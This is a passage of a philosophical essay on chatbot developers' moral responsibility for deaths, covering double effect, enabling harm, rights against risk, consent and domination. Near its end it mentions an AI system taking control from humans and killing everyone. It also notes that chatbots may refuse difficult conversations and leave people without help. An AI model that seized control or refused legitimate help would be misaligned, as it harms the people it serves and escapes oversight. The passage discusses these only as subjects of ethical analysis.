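Jeff McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that Quinn's definition of direct agency cannot properly separate two cases. In one, someone asks a wealthy uncle to go out in a storm and close the car windows, knowing there is a one in a million chance that lightning will kill him. In the other, an heir sends the uncle out on the same errand, hoping that lightning will kill him. McMahan instead counts an act as direct agency if the agent intends an effect on someone that is harmful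 in itself, that the agent knows is harmful under another description, or that the agent believes is enough to create a high probability of serious harm.

A 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the figure for vulnerable users in version B, is not a high probability by ordinary standards. Under McMahan's version, the developer would therefore not count as directly causing the deaths, but the design could still be wrong on other grounds. If the developer wants users to feel attached to its chatbot, and knows that this attachment leaves some of them isolated and dependent, it intends something it knows is bad for them. The dependence is the harm that needs special justification, and the deaths are a further foreseen result.

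McMahan's definition also deals with one person at a time. It leaves open whether a developer creates a high probability of serious harm by exposing a million people to a small risk when the developer can be nearly certain that some of them will die.

Whether a real company seeks this kind of engagement is a factual question, and Hills's account suggests what evidence to look for. A company intends heavy use if it sets targets for hours of use, chooses between versions of a model by which one keeps people talking, and treats a fall in late-night sessions as a problem to fix. If it measures whether people finished what they came to do, and adds reminders to take a break, heavy use looks more like a foreseen side effect, as in Bratman's example of a runner wearing down his shoes. Internal records are better evidence than outsiders' impressions, partly because people more readily call a side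 effect intentional when they disapprove of it.

If the records did show that a developer sought dependence, the whole release would not necessarily be wrong under the doctrine. The developer could remove the engagement tuning and keep everything else, so only the good that the tuning adds can justify it. If the tuning accounted for 40 of the 100 deaths in version A and none of the 1,000 rescues, the rescues could not justify those 40 deaths.

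The developer might reply that revenue from heavy users pays for free access, which saves lives. If so, the company is using its most dependent users to fund a benefit for everyone else, which is close to what Quinn objected to.

A merely indirect harm does not deserve a light penalty either. In another case from Fischer and colleagues, someone moves a bomb away from some valuable books and leaves it on a table where Mary is working, without telling her. This is indirect agency because Mary's presence serves no purpose, but it is hardly easier to justify than sending her to fetch the bomb. A developer that knows its chatbot gives a lethal answer about infants, and leaves it in place because fixing it would be expensive, is in much the same position.

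### Is proportionality doing all the work?

Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre object that the fourth condition is too vague to explain anything. It requires a good enough reason, but what makes a reason good enough has to be argued on other grounds. McIntyre's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the tactical bomber. International humanitarian law requires armies to take all feasible precautions, to warn civilians when circumstances permit, and to move them away from military targets where feasible. Philosophers' versions of the example almost never mention these duties, which do not follow from the four conditions.

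A company could recite all four conditions for a release without answering the questions that matter most in practice. These include whether users had a clear warning, whether the developer kept children away from features that are dangerous for them, and how much testing was enough.

Calling a harm a side effect can make it look less avoidable than it is. The textbook case of double effect is a doctor who gives a dying patient morphine to relieve pain, foreseeing that it will hasten death. McIntyre points out that opioids rarely hasten death when used properly, and that the mistaken belief that they do may lead doctors to leave patients in pain. Developers could make the opposite error. If they assume that a useful chatbot will inevitably cause a certain number of deaths, they may stop looking for a version that is just as useful and causes fewer deaths.

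Defenders of the doctrine can keep its central comparison without claiming that the doctrine is a complete test. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (Nelkin and Rickless 2014) defends a secular version based on Quinn's, for cases where some harm is necessary to achieve a good and no lesser harm would do. On this kind of view, other moral principles decide how much benefit is enough to justify an ordinary side effect, and double effect requires more benefit when the agent uses the victims. This seems right for chatbots. It means that the doctrine adds little to an assessment of medical errors but a good deal to an assessment of engagement.

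### Does intention affect permissibility?

T. M. Scanlon thinks that an agent's intentions can show what is wrong with how the agent reasoned, but do not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. Suppose two companies release identical chatbots with identical safeguards, and the same number of deaths follow. One company made its chatbot warm because users asked for warmth, and the other because lonely people would find it hard to stop using. It would be strange to tell a regulator to ban only the second product, and a user choosing between them would have no reason to care about the companies' motives.

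FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, thinks objections like this misunderstand how intention enters the doctrine. He distinguishes a type of act from a particular agent's performance of it. Applied to the two companies, the question would be whether a plan that uses nobody could justify releasing a chatbot as warm as this one. If so, both may release it, though the second company has bad motives. If nothing but the profits from dependence could justify that much warmth, neither may release it.

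Scanlon's objection is strongest on the day of release, when the two products are still identical. They probably won't stay that way. If a new safeguard shortens conversations, only the company that wants users to depend on its product has a reason to drop it. Even someone who accepts Scanlon's view should want to know a developer's aims, because they help predict how it will treat users later.

Reibetanz (1998) raises a different difficulty for Quinn in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*. If using people for objectionable reasons is what makes direct agency wrong, then any act done for those reasons should be wrong, including acts the doctrine is supposed to permit. For example, a company could add an effective safeguard for vulnerable users only because it wants to keep them alive as a source of income. Its reasons would be objectionable, but it should obviously still add the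 safeguard.

### Intending a risk and intending a death

A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient does not intend the patient's death, but McIntyre argues that the surgeon does intend to impose a risk of death, because the risky operation is the means of escaping a greater risk. A parent who throws a child from a burning building also intends to impose such a risk. Both seem to act rightly, but the doctrine cannot explain why by treating the risk as a side effect.

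A chatbot that continues a conversation with a suicidal user raises the same issue. Refusing to talk may leave the person alone, and continuing may go badly. A developer that has the chatbot continue is deliberately exposing the user to one risk to reduce another. If the user's overall risk falls, as it does for vulnerable users in version C, the best justification is that the user is better off, along with whatever consent they can give.

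Version B raises the vulnerable users' risk, so the developer cannot use the surgeon's justification. It would have to say that it merely foresees their added risk while benefiting other people. That may accurately describe its intentions, but it gives those users no reason to accept the result.

### Double effect in business

Business ethicists have mostly applied the doctrine to dangerous products. In 1997, Manuel Velasquez and Neil Brady argued that it allows a company to sell a drug with potentially fatal side effects only if the drug also saves lives. Lawrence Masek objected in 2000 that this rule would forbid selling cars and alcohol, and he defended a less restrictive version. Under the stricter rule, as under limited aggregation, version A could go ahead, but a chatbot that contributed to deaths and merely saved people time could not.

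*Responsibility in World Business*, a 2004 collection edited by Lene Bomann-Larsen and Oddny Wiggen, applied the doctrine to the harmful side effects of corporate activity. Walzer's addition suits companies particularly well because their harms are usually unintended, so a test of intention alone would excuse nearly all of them, and because companies can often reduce those harms by spending money.

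Gould argues that double effect determines only whether an act is permissible, and that "even permissible injuries call for reparation". The developer of version A could therefore owe compensation even if releasing the system was permissible. It often wouldn't know whom to pay, but it could pay into a fund, or compensate families who show that its system probably contributed to the harm.

### Who bears the harm

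Together with Walzer's requirement, the doctrine would permit a release if it involves no deception, it does not depend on harming or exploiting users, its expected good is large, and the developer has done what it reasonably can, at its own expense, to reduce the deaths. Version A could qualify once the developer added the precise safeguard.

Version B could also qualify if the developer had no way to protect or exclude the vulnerable million, which is unlikely. Its deaths are also unintended, and its totals are the same as version A's. Proportionality compares the good with the harm, and in its usual form it does not depend on whether the same people receive both. Cataldo's five considerations do not include this either. McIntyre similarly says that consent in medicine does not naturally belong under proportionality.

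Walzer's requirement helps a little, because a developer seriously trying to reduce deaths will look for the people most at risk and protect them first. But it requires only effort, which may fail. If 100 deaths a year remain among people who gain almost nothing from the system, neither the four conditions nor Walzer's addition explains why those people should bear that risk for the benefit of the other 999 million.

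## Whether other people's choices reduce the developer's responsibility

Double effect concerns what a developer intends. Many of the deaths in dispute also depend on what a user later chooses to do, such as acting on a reply or attacking someone with the system's help. Developers often cite these choices as a reason to hold them less responsible.

### Causing, enabling and allowing harm

Philosophers have usually divided conduct that leads to harm into doing harm and merely allowing it. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland note that psychologists who study causal judgment treat enabling as a separate idea. Roughly, someone enables a harm by supplying a means or removing an obstacle for another person, who then does the harm.

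Suppose a man in crisis tells a chatbot that his life is hopeless. The chatbot agrees and encourages him to end it, and he kills himself. If he would otherwise have lived, the encouragement helped to cause his death, even though he acted himself. If a friend had encouraged him, most people would blame the friend. It makes little sense to blame a chatbot, so the question is whether the people who built and released it are to blame.

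Suppose a man planning an attack asks a chatbot when a building is busiest, and it tells him. He supplies the aim and the violence, so the chatbot only enables the harm. How bad it is to answer him depends partly on what he has revealed. A shopkeeper does nothing wrong by selling a kitchen knife to a stranger, but does wrong by selling one to a man who has just threatened his wife, even if the shop next door would have sold him one.

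Similarly, a rival's plans can change how many deaths a developer's release adds, but they do not turn harm the developer does into harm it merely allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses Franz, an SS officer who tortures someone to death. Franz still killed the victim, even though his colleague Hans would have done the same thing if Franz had stayed at home.

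Suppose a woman hints at an emergency, a chatbot replies with tips for sleeping better, and she dies. If she would have been in the same danger without the chatbot, it allowed her death rather than caused it.

Some philosophers think the difference between doing and allowing does not matter morally in itself. In James Rachels's example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under water and lets him drown. Jones seems just as bad. Quinn replied that the distinction mainly affects what it takes to justify an act, and that an unjustified failure to save someone can be as bad as an unjustified killing. On this view, a careless developer may be as blameworthy for missed emergencies as for harmful encouragement, but a careful one can more easily justify missing a few emergencies than encouraging a few suicides.

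Anthropic gives some weight to whether Claude would cause a harm directly or assist a human who does. In rules for Claude quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), it lists this among several things to consider about a possible harm, and adds that being a distant cause is not good either.

### Inviting people to confide

Missing a person's cry for help is more than a failure to rescue them if they would otherwise have found help elsewhere, as with the man with chest pain.

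Even when nobody else would have helped, the developer may have owed the user something. Foot pointed out that an actor can spoil a performance by failing to turn up. The rest of the cast was relying on the actor, whereas a stranger who stays at home does nothing to the play. A company that presents its chatbot as an attentive listener is more like the actor, because it invites users to rely on it.

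Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, develops this idea through the law on fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must act in someone else's interest. A fiduciary duty can arise when one party undertakes to act for another, who reasonably relies on that undertaking. Lange argues that developers make such an undertaking when they design assistants to express concern and invite reliance, and that the duty can hold even if the contract disclaims it. The undertaking is stronger when the system offers emotional support or sensitive advice, when it invites personal disclosure, and when the developer designs it for long-term use. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant meets all three conditions once someone has used it for months and trusted it with personal information.

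The resulting duty includes finding out about harm. A user who reads one reply at a time may not notice a slow drift into delusion, but the developer can see the pattern across many conversations. Lange holds that a developer that could detect such a pattern but doesn't look for it has failed in its duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm. The developer also needs a plan for responding to any pattern it finds. Lange acknowledges that this monitoring would give companies more power over their users.

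Lange's argument covers long relationships, so it doesn't obviously apply to someone who opens the app for the first time in a crisis. A more modest principle might apply. US law generally does not require strangers to rescue each other, but a person who starts a rescue must take reasonable care. A developer whose chatbot answers people in crisis has arguably started a rescue.

Ending the conversation does not necessarily avoid the problem. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of Woollard's book, mentions the puzzle of whether someone who pulls away a safety net from under a falling person does harm or allows it. A developer that cuts off a risky conversation removes a net it provided itself, which looks more like allowing harm. This conclusion is less convincing if the user stopped confiding in friends because the chatbot was always available.

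If developers owe users help, that duty affects which safeguards they should choose. With the blunt safeguard in the consequentialist example, 100 people who would otherwise have been saved would die. A developer that has invited people to rely on its help cannot easily give those deaths less weight on the grounds that they are only failures to rescue.

### When a later choice breaks the chain

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person usually breaks the causal chain between an earlier act and a harm. If a shop sells a climber a sound rope and he chooses a route beyond his ability, the shop is not responsible for his fall.

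Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2025 that OpenAI wanted to give adults freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool". *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) quotes the remark and objects that this approach tends to blame misuse on users rather than on inadequate safeguards. The trust is reasonable for nearly everyone, but if only one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users meant to hurt somebody, that would be 1,200 people.

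*Operational Agency* (2026) cites the US tort rule that a later act does not break the chain of causation between the first person's conduct and the harm if it falls within the risk that conduct created. For example, a landlord who leaves a front door without a lock cannot put all the blame on the burglar, because locks are meant to prevent burglary. According to the paper, a malicious user's prompt can break the chain, but the developer may still share liability if it carelessly built a tool that was easy to exploit.

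Blaming an attacker more does not require blaming the developer less. As *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) explains, the philosopher Luciano Floridi assigns full moral responsibility by default to everyone who causally contributed to an outcome, whatever they intended. Taken literally, this would include the company that supplied the electricity, but Floridi allows exceptions. The paper's conditions for holding toolmakers responsible are that they could reasonably foresee the harm and had enough power to prevent it. The electricity company meets neither condition, but a chatbot developer often meets both, at least for common types of harm.

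Many of the people most at risk do not make the kind of choice that Hart and Honoré had in mind. Children may not understand what they are doing. An adult in crisis may want something tonight that they would reject next week. Someone whose delusions a chatbot has reinforced is acting on false beliefs, and the developer's own product has damaged the judgment that the developer's excuse depends on.

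Techdirt's *Human Problems* objects that suicide has no single cause and that AI is the latest technological scapegoat. The first point is correct and a good reason not to treat a chatbot as the whole explanation for a death. But a user's other troubles are also a reason for the developer to take more care.

Warnings do little to make such choices freer. Maitra and colleagues ask why teenagers can freely use companion apps that are misleading enough to need a reminder that the AI is not a person. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), an interview study of companion users, concludes that platforms profit from emotional engagement while pushing responsibility for the harm onto users. Rules against misuse are also weak evidence of care if companies rarely enforce them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reports no known case of a model maker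 going to court to enforce its responsible-use terms, even after clear misuse.

The argument from free choice is weakest for bystanders, because a murdered stranger had no say in the attack or the use of the chatbot. The attacker deserves most of the blame, but the victim's family can still reasonably ask why the developer did not take an easy precaution.

### Do other good uses excuse the developer?

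Another excuse is that general-purpose tools have many good uses. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, compared model makers with the makers of web browsers and word processors, who cannot prevent every harmful use of their products. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Howard warned that if the creators of such tools were liable, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" could make them.

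Long before AI, sellers of other technologies argued that their customers' choices reduced their own responsibility. Orbach, in *Indirect Free Riding on the Wheels of Commerce*, traces one version of this argument to a 1912 patent case. In its 1984 ruling on Sony's Betamax video recorder, the US Supreme Court held that selling copying equipment is not contributory copyright infringement if the equipment is "merely capable of substantial noninfringing uses". *The "Betamax Decision"* (2004), a blog post, objects that governments restrict guns because their harmful uses are so serious, even though people use most guns unobjectionably.

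Grimmelmann and Widder (2024), in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, examine the excuse that a technology has good uses as well as harmful ones. They find it intuitive at first but puzzling on reflection. The good uses do not undo the harmful ones, so it is unclear why they should relieve a provider of responsibility it would ordinarily have. Grimmelmann and Widder conclude that the excuse is persuasive only in some circumstances. They identify six factors that explain when it works and use them to assess generative AI.

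One good reason to excuse a provider is that it may be unable to remove the harmful uses without losing the good ones. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) compares a computer with a toaster, which cannot design a bioweapon but "also cannot do much besides make toast". A computer is useful because it is flexible, and that flexibility makes it impossible to block every misuse.

This defence works fairly well when a chatbot answers an ordinary question about a building's opening hours, but badly when a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, because it can help people with their email without doing that. Preventing every such reply may be technically hard, but the developer would lose nothing of value by doing so.

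*Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) argues that the maker of a narrow tool, such as a medical diagnostic system, can foresee harms better than the maker of a general-purpose one. That is true of unusual uses, but not of conversations about suicide, which OpenAI can foresee because it counts them.

The excuse also weakens when the product promotes the harmful use. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) argues that open-source developers should not be liable for misuse, but only if their models "do not encourage such misuse". US law on online speech may follow a similar principle. Section 230 protects websites from liability for much of what their users post, but Stanford HAI warns that the more a company shapes a model's speech to its own preferences, the less likely it is to keep that protection. This gives companies a reason not to make their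 models safer, since doing so also means shaping what the models say.

### Knives, roads, novels and chatbots

A chatbot developer can know a great deal about its users' conversations and can change the product after people start using it, whereas a knife maker doesn't know what happens in its customers' kitchens.

| Product | Responds to the individual? | Can the maker see harm developing? | Can the maker change it after release? |
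|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife | No | No | Only by recalling it |
| Road | No | Yes, from crash records | Yes, slowly |
| Novel | No | Hardly | Only in new editions |
| Chatbot on the company's servers | Yes | Yes, sometimes within one conversation | Yes, for everyone at once |
| Model that users download and run | Yes | Usually not | Not in existing copies |

Drivers choose their own speed, but if several people die on the same bend every year and the highway authority never puts up a warning sign, the authority is still partly responsible. A chatbot developer is in a similar position, except that it can sometimes also tell which user is at risk.

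*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with novels and video games. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, suicides among young men reportedly rose, apparently because some identified with its hero. Goethe added a warning verse to a 1775 edition, but he could not change copies people already owned or know how each reader was reacting. Voinea and colleagues think novelists usually owe readers only basic care, such as leaving out material they know could lead to harm.

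Voinea and colleagues' test for responsibility is whether a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen the harm and taken steps to prevent it. They argue that a chatbot company is more responsible than a novelist, even though it has less control over each sentence, because it can monitor conversations and intervene. When Replika's chatbots sexually harassed users, for example, the company updated them to reduce erotic role-play. Companies also weaken the boundary between fiction and life by giving chatbots memories and having them say they missed the user.

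The comparison with fiction suits companion chatbots better than medical advice, since a parent asking about a baby's fever wants real advice. But the argument about foresight and control applies to both. Under that argument, a company could try to reduce its responsibility by monitoring less, though Lange's duty to find out about harm would close this loophole.

Developers that let people download a model give up most of their later control, so they can do less after something goes wrong. Because they chose to give up that control, they have more reason to test the model thoroughly first. For companies that keep control, Voinea and colleagues think that if a companion chatbot keeps causing grave harm despite serious efforts to fix it, the company may have to restrict it or take it off the market.

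### Blame for deaths and credit for rescues

A developer cannot consistently take credit for the 1,000 people a year that version A of the invented example saves while disclaiming the 100 deaths because those people made their own choices. Someone who survives because a chatbot told them to call an ambulance also chose to call one, so if users' choices cancel the developer's part in the deaths, they should cancel its part in the rescues too.

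The reverse asymmetry, in which developers are blamed for harm more readily than they are credited for benefits, is easier to defend. *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) argues that credit and blame for the output of these systems do not follow the same pattern. One possible explanation for developers is that doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm, as Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue (reported in Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, 2025). Another is that people expect reasonable care as a matter of course, so a surgeon who has saved 1,000 patients is not excused for operating drunk on the next one.

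But the surgeon's successes do matter when a hospital decides whether to offer the operation. Similarly, the 1,000 people whom version A saves count towards the case for releasing it, whether or not the developer deserves praise for them. Saving them does not excuse the developer for leaving out the precise safeguard.

A company that is blamed for harm but not credited for benefits has another reason, besides the fear of lawsuits, to refuse difficult conversations. Outside reviewers could reduce this incentive by also examining refusals and holding the company responsible for those that leave people without help.

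## Rights against risk, consent and fair exchange of risks

People may have a complaint as soon as a developer exposes them to danger, whoever is to blame if someone later dies. Double effect could not explain why the million vulnerable users in version B of the invented example should bear extra risk for everyone else. A theory of rights seems better suited to that question because it starts from what each person can demand.

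Most people accept a right not to be killed. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a risk of violating such a right can be and still count as a violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that if any risk counts, nobody may drive in a town where other people live. Requiring everyone's consent would not solve the problem, since a single resident could veto everyone else's driving, just as a single objection could shut down a chatbot with a billion users. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

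A right against actual harm alone would permit some acts that wrong people without harming them. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, imagines a man who loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the neighbour never finds out. The neighbour is unharmed, but he surely had a right that the man not do this. A company that secretly switched off its safeguards for a million users, just to see what happened, would wrong them in the same way even if none of them were harmed.

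### Drawing a line

One compromise is to recognize a right against high risks only. Judith Jarvis Thomson considered this idea and rejected it. Nozick had already noted that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so a theory that sets no minimum size for harms has no obvious reason to set a minimum probability.

The difficulty gets worse when a risk is spread over many people. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, describes a man who wants to dump a toxic chemical cheaply. Dumping it in a pond would expose one neighbour to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, while dumping it in a river would expose a million people to a risk of 1 in a million each. If only risks above a threshold between those two figures infringe rights, then using the pond infringes someone's rights and using the river doesn't, even though using the river has about a 63% chance of killing somebody.

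A developer with a billion users is in the same position as the man at the river. Under the same risk threshold, the harm in version A infringes nobody's rights even though 100 people die, because each user's added risk is only 1 in 10 million. The threshold does protect the vulnerable users in version B, whose added risk is 1 in 10,000.

It would not protect bystanders. Suppose that ten of the 100 deaths in version A were murders of people who had never used the chatbot. With roughly 7 billion non-users, each faced a risk of about 1 in 700 million, which is below any plausible threshold.

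Smith keeps a threshold but measures risk by how abnormal the harm would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need. Making toast could start a fire that kills a neighbour, but only if something else went wrong, such as an unnoticed electrical fault. Suppose the man with the revolver picks it at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which is loaded. The risk to his neighbour is tiny, but the neighbour's death would need no special explanation, because one of the revolvers was loaded. On Smith's account, the man infringes his neighbour's rights and the person making toast does not.

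Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so if a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, the bad reply may need no more explanation than the good ones. That would make it more like the revolver. A death that could happen only after several separate safeguards failed would be more like the toaster fire. Known faults also count against a developer. After OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, another failure of that kind was hardly abnormal.

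The account is less convincing when the numbers are very large. Smith accepts that dumping the chemical in the river could be better than using the pond if a high fence and penalties for trespassing kept people away from the river. This could hold even if so many people lived downstream that one of them would probably get past the fence and die. A developer with a billion users can predict that abnormal deaths will happen, and it seems wrong to ignore them just because each would need a long explanation.

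### Rights that can give way

McCarthy drops the threshold and holds that people have a right against every risk of harm, however small, but that infringing it is often permissible. He builds on Thomson's idea that a permissible act can still infringe someone's rights. His example is someone who suddenly needs a drug to survive and takes it from the supply of a person who is away on holiday. Taking the drug is permissible, but the taker owes the owner compensation because it infringes the owner's rights.

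The greater the burden an infringement places on the right-holder, the more good it must do to be justified. McCarthy measures that burden by multiplying the harm by its probability. The pleasure of a Sunday drive justifies the tiny risk to people who live along the road. Outside special cases such as self-defence, no amount of good justifies exposing someone to high levels of radiation without their consent.

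Version A easily passes for users, since each gains ten times as much safety as they lose. The bystanders' burdens are tiny, and 1,000 rescues a year would probably justify them. But McCarthy thinks that rights can add up across people, so 7 billion small infringements matter more than one. He admits that nobody has a good theory of how to add them.

Version B is harder to justify. McCarthy mentions, without committing himself to it, a further condition from Thomson that at least one person must gain more than the holder of the right loses. Each vulnerable user's yearly risk rises by 99 in a million, while everybody else's falls by 1 in a million. If we measure gains and losses by people's prospects, as McCarthy does, nobody gains nearly as much as any vulnerable user loses, so Version B fails this condition even though it saves a net 900 lives a year.

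Smith reports the objection that McCarthy's view makes rights too weak. A right doesn't seem to count for much if wanting a slice of toast is enough to override it. McCarthy suspects that people make the opposite mistake and take very small risks to very large numbers of people too lightly. The objection has some force for everyday activities like making toast, but McCarthy's suspicion seems right about products with a billion users.

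Someone who infringes a right against risk also owes compensation. They could pay everyone who bore the risk, or only those who suffer harm. McCarthy prefers the second method for most risks because it needs far fewer payments and nobody has to know the probability of harm. He argues that a guarantee of full compensation leaves people no worse off for having borne the risk.

Compensation works for a broken window but not for a death, since the victim cannot receive the money. Often the developer also wouldn't know which families to pay.

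### Fair terms

Another approach looks at the terms on which people bear a risk. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek defends a right against risk in *Imposing risk* (2017). In an earlier article, he argued that exposing people to risk limits their freedom even if no harm follows, much as laying traps where they might walk does. A reviewer for Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, found this unconvincing. But the comparison with traps suits chatbots fairly well, because a user can't tell in advance which conversations are safe.

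The size of a risk depends on how one describes the activity. According to Jotwell, Oberdiek's book also argues that people who impose risks must describe them in a way they can justify to others. In version B, a developer could truthfully say that its system contributes to the death of 1 user in 10 million each year, but the figure for vulnerable users is 1 in 10,000. A developer that published only the first figure would not be offering vulnerable users fair terms.

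The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson also starts from a right not to be exposed to risk. The difficulty is saying when others may override that right. Part of his answer is that they may expose someone to a risk if this is part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her ...". Drivers endanger each other, for example, but each gets to drive in return. Hansson adds in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk that people in a complex society must also be able to exchange risks and benefits of different kinds.

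Versions A and C can meet Hansson's condition for users because everyone's overall risk falls. Version B can meet it only if the vulnerable users get something else of comparable value.

Bystanders may also benefit from a chatbot they never use, for example when a relative learns from it that a bystander's headache is an emergency. If the system prevented more than ten deaths a year among non-users, they would be safer as a group, but nobody has measured whether it does. The average would also hide large differences in risk, since a woman whose violent former partner uses the chatbot is in far more danger than most people. She needs protection against that danger, such as an effective way to report him.

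*Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) implies that a company cannot defend version B by pointing out that its vulnerable users benefit from modern technology in general. Steigleder allows practices that permanently endanger people only if they prevent greater risks and leave each person's rights better protected. A practice may not endanger one group merely to make others safer. He also distinguishes between justifying a practice and justifying what people do within it. Financial markets may be justified even though some of the risks that traders impose on outsiders are not. Likewise, chatbots as a whole could be justified even if a particular company's engagement tuning is not.

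Steigleder accepts some inequality because a more equal distribution might leave everyone worse off. In return, he wants society to act as an insurer, where those who benefit most pay the most and those who bear the most risk have the first claim on help. He also requires that people generally have a chance to leave the disadvantaged group. For chatbots, this would mean helping vulnerable users recover as well as protecting them during conversations.

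### What agreeing to the terms can show

Consent offers a simpler justification, since people may accept risks that others would not otherwise be allowed to impose on them. McCarthy thinks that even someone with a good enough reason to impose a risk should normally ask first, unless asking would be too much trouble. Drivers have that excuse because they cannot find everyone they might hit. A chatbot company can ask its users on screen, so it has that excuse only for bystanders.

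Companies already ask users to accept their terms of service. Tapping "agree" shows that a user had a chance to read the rules, and it may create a contract, but it is poor evidence that the user understood that using the chatbot might contribute to their death. From a rule against using the product for self-harm, users learn what they must not do, but not how the chatbot might affect someone who is already suicidal. A user who breaks that rule does not thereby agree to be harmed, and no user can accept the terms on behalf of a stranger.

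Informed consent in medicine requires more. The patient has to be told about the important risks and the alternatives, understand them, decide freely and be able to stop. A chatbot company would have to tell users about the risks for people like them, because the average risk would mislead the vulnerable users in version B.

The company would also have to admit how uncertain its figures are. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* observes that for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. Suppose a company puts the yearly risk at 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1% chance that it is really 1 in 10,000. A user should then put the risk at about 1.1 in a million, 11 times the company's figure, and nearly all of that comes from the chance that the company is wrong.

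No developer has reliable figures of this kind yet, so users can at best agree to an unknown risk. People who volunteer for early drug trials do something similar, and their consent is worth having. But researchers tell them the drug is experimental and are supposed to tell them if new dangers appear.

Even informed consent may not justify very much. Steigleder imagines a worker who takes a job with dangerous chemicals because he badly needs the money. His agreement does not entitle the employer to expose him to the chemicals if she could easily make the work safer. A surgeon's patient may have equally few options, but the employer could provide better conditions and exploits the worker's situation by not doing so. If she has taken every possible precaution and he accepts the remaining danger, she still owes him and his family support if he comes to harm.

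Someone who confides in a free chatbot because they cannot afford a therapist is in a similar position to the worker. Their choice to use it is a good reason to allow the conversation, but it does not excuse the company for leaving out a cheap safeguard.

### Children and people in crisis

Parents usually consent for children, but only within limits. They may agree to a dangerous operation because the child needs it, but they have no comparable authority to let a company endanger their child for the benefit of other users. Parental consent therefore could not justify version B.

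Requiring a parent's permission can also keep teenagers from getting help. A teenager whose father beats him may need advice but be unable to ask his father for permission to seek it. A sensible compromise might be to let teenagers ask for help without permission, but require it for features that encourage long-term attachment, such as companion characters. A developer would still have to guess which users are teenagers.

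The terms an adult accepted earlier, while calm, are weak evidence of what they would accept during a crisis. Developers could ask more useful questions while users are well, such as whom to contact in an emergency or whether the chatbot should keep suggesting help after they refuse it. If a user agrees to this, the chatbot would have some authority to persist.

Many people will never answer such questions because they don't expect a crisis. The developer then has to choose for them. Because it can't justify that choice by their consent, it has to show that the choice serves their own interests, as version C plausibly does.

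### Who has a say

Even a fair distribution of risk can leave people with no control over it. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, ask who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who bears it. When a company decides and benefits while others bear the risk, it has less reason to be careful.

The philosophers Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm apply the idea of domination to risk. In republican political theory, domination means arbitrary power over other people. On their account, one party dominates another if the second depends on the first, has less power, and cannot limit the first party's ability to expose them to danger. Their example is a trial of self-driving taxis. The passengers depend on the company, but they chose the ride and the company is accountable to them. Other road users did not choose to take part and can do little except campaign for a ban.

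Chatbot users resemble the passengers, and the potential victims of attacks resemble the other road users. But chatbot users are in a weaker position than passengers, because a ride soon ends, while someone may rely on a chatbot for months, during which the company can change its safeguards overnight. Version C benefits its vulnerable users, but if nobody outside the company can stop it from switching to version B, their safety depends on the company choosing to keep version C.

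Douglas and colleagues think that developers' ethical responsibilities can prevent dependence from turning into domination. This is too optimistic if developers also judge whether they have met those responsibilities. The paper quotes a definition on which power is arbitrary unless it is constrained from outside by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about. A company's internal guidelines do not meet that standard, since the company can rewrite them, as OpenAI did with its guidelines on self-harm before launching GPT-4o. Laws could meet it, as could an independent body with the power to delay a release.

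Giving every person a veto would bring back paralysis. Representation is more realistic, and could mean giving parents, stalking victims and people who have survived a suicidal crisis seats on the body that reviews safeguards. They would see dangers that the average user never encounters. A regulator alone might miss these dangers, since its officials usually neither benefit from the product nor bear its risks.

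### One risk that everyone shares

The deaths discussed so far are separate events in a world that carries on. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) considers the danger that a highly capable AI system could take control from humans and perhaps kill everyone. He compares its developer to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passengers. Unlike the developer, the driver asks the passengers before taking the risk.

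If a release had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000. A product that gave each person a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying would have the same expected toll and put each person at the same risk. But the product would almost certainly kill around 8,000 people, while the release would almost certainly kill nobody but could kill everyone.

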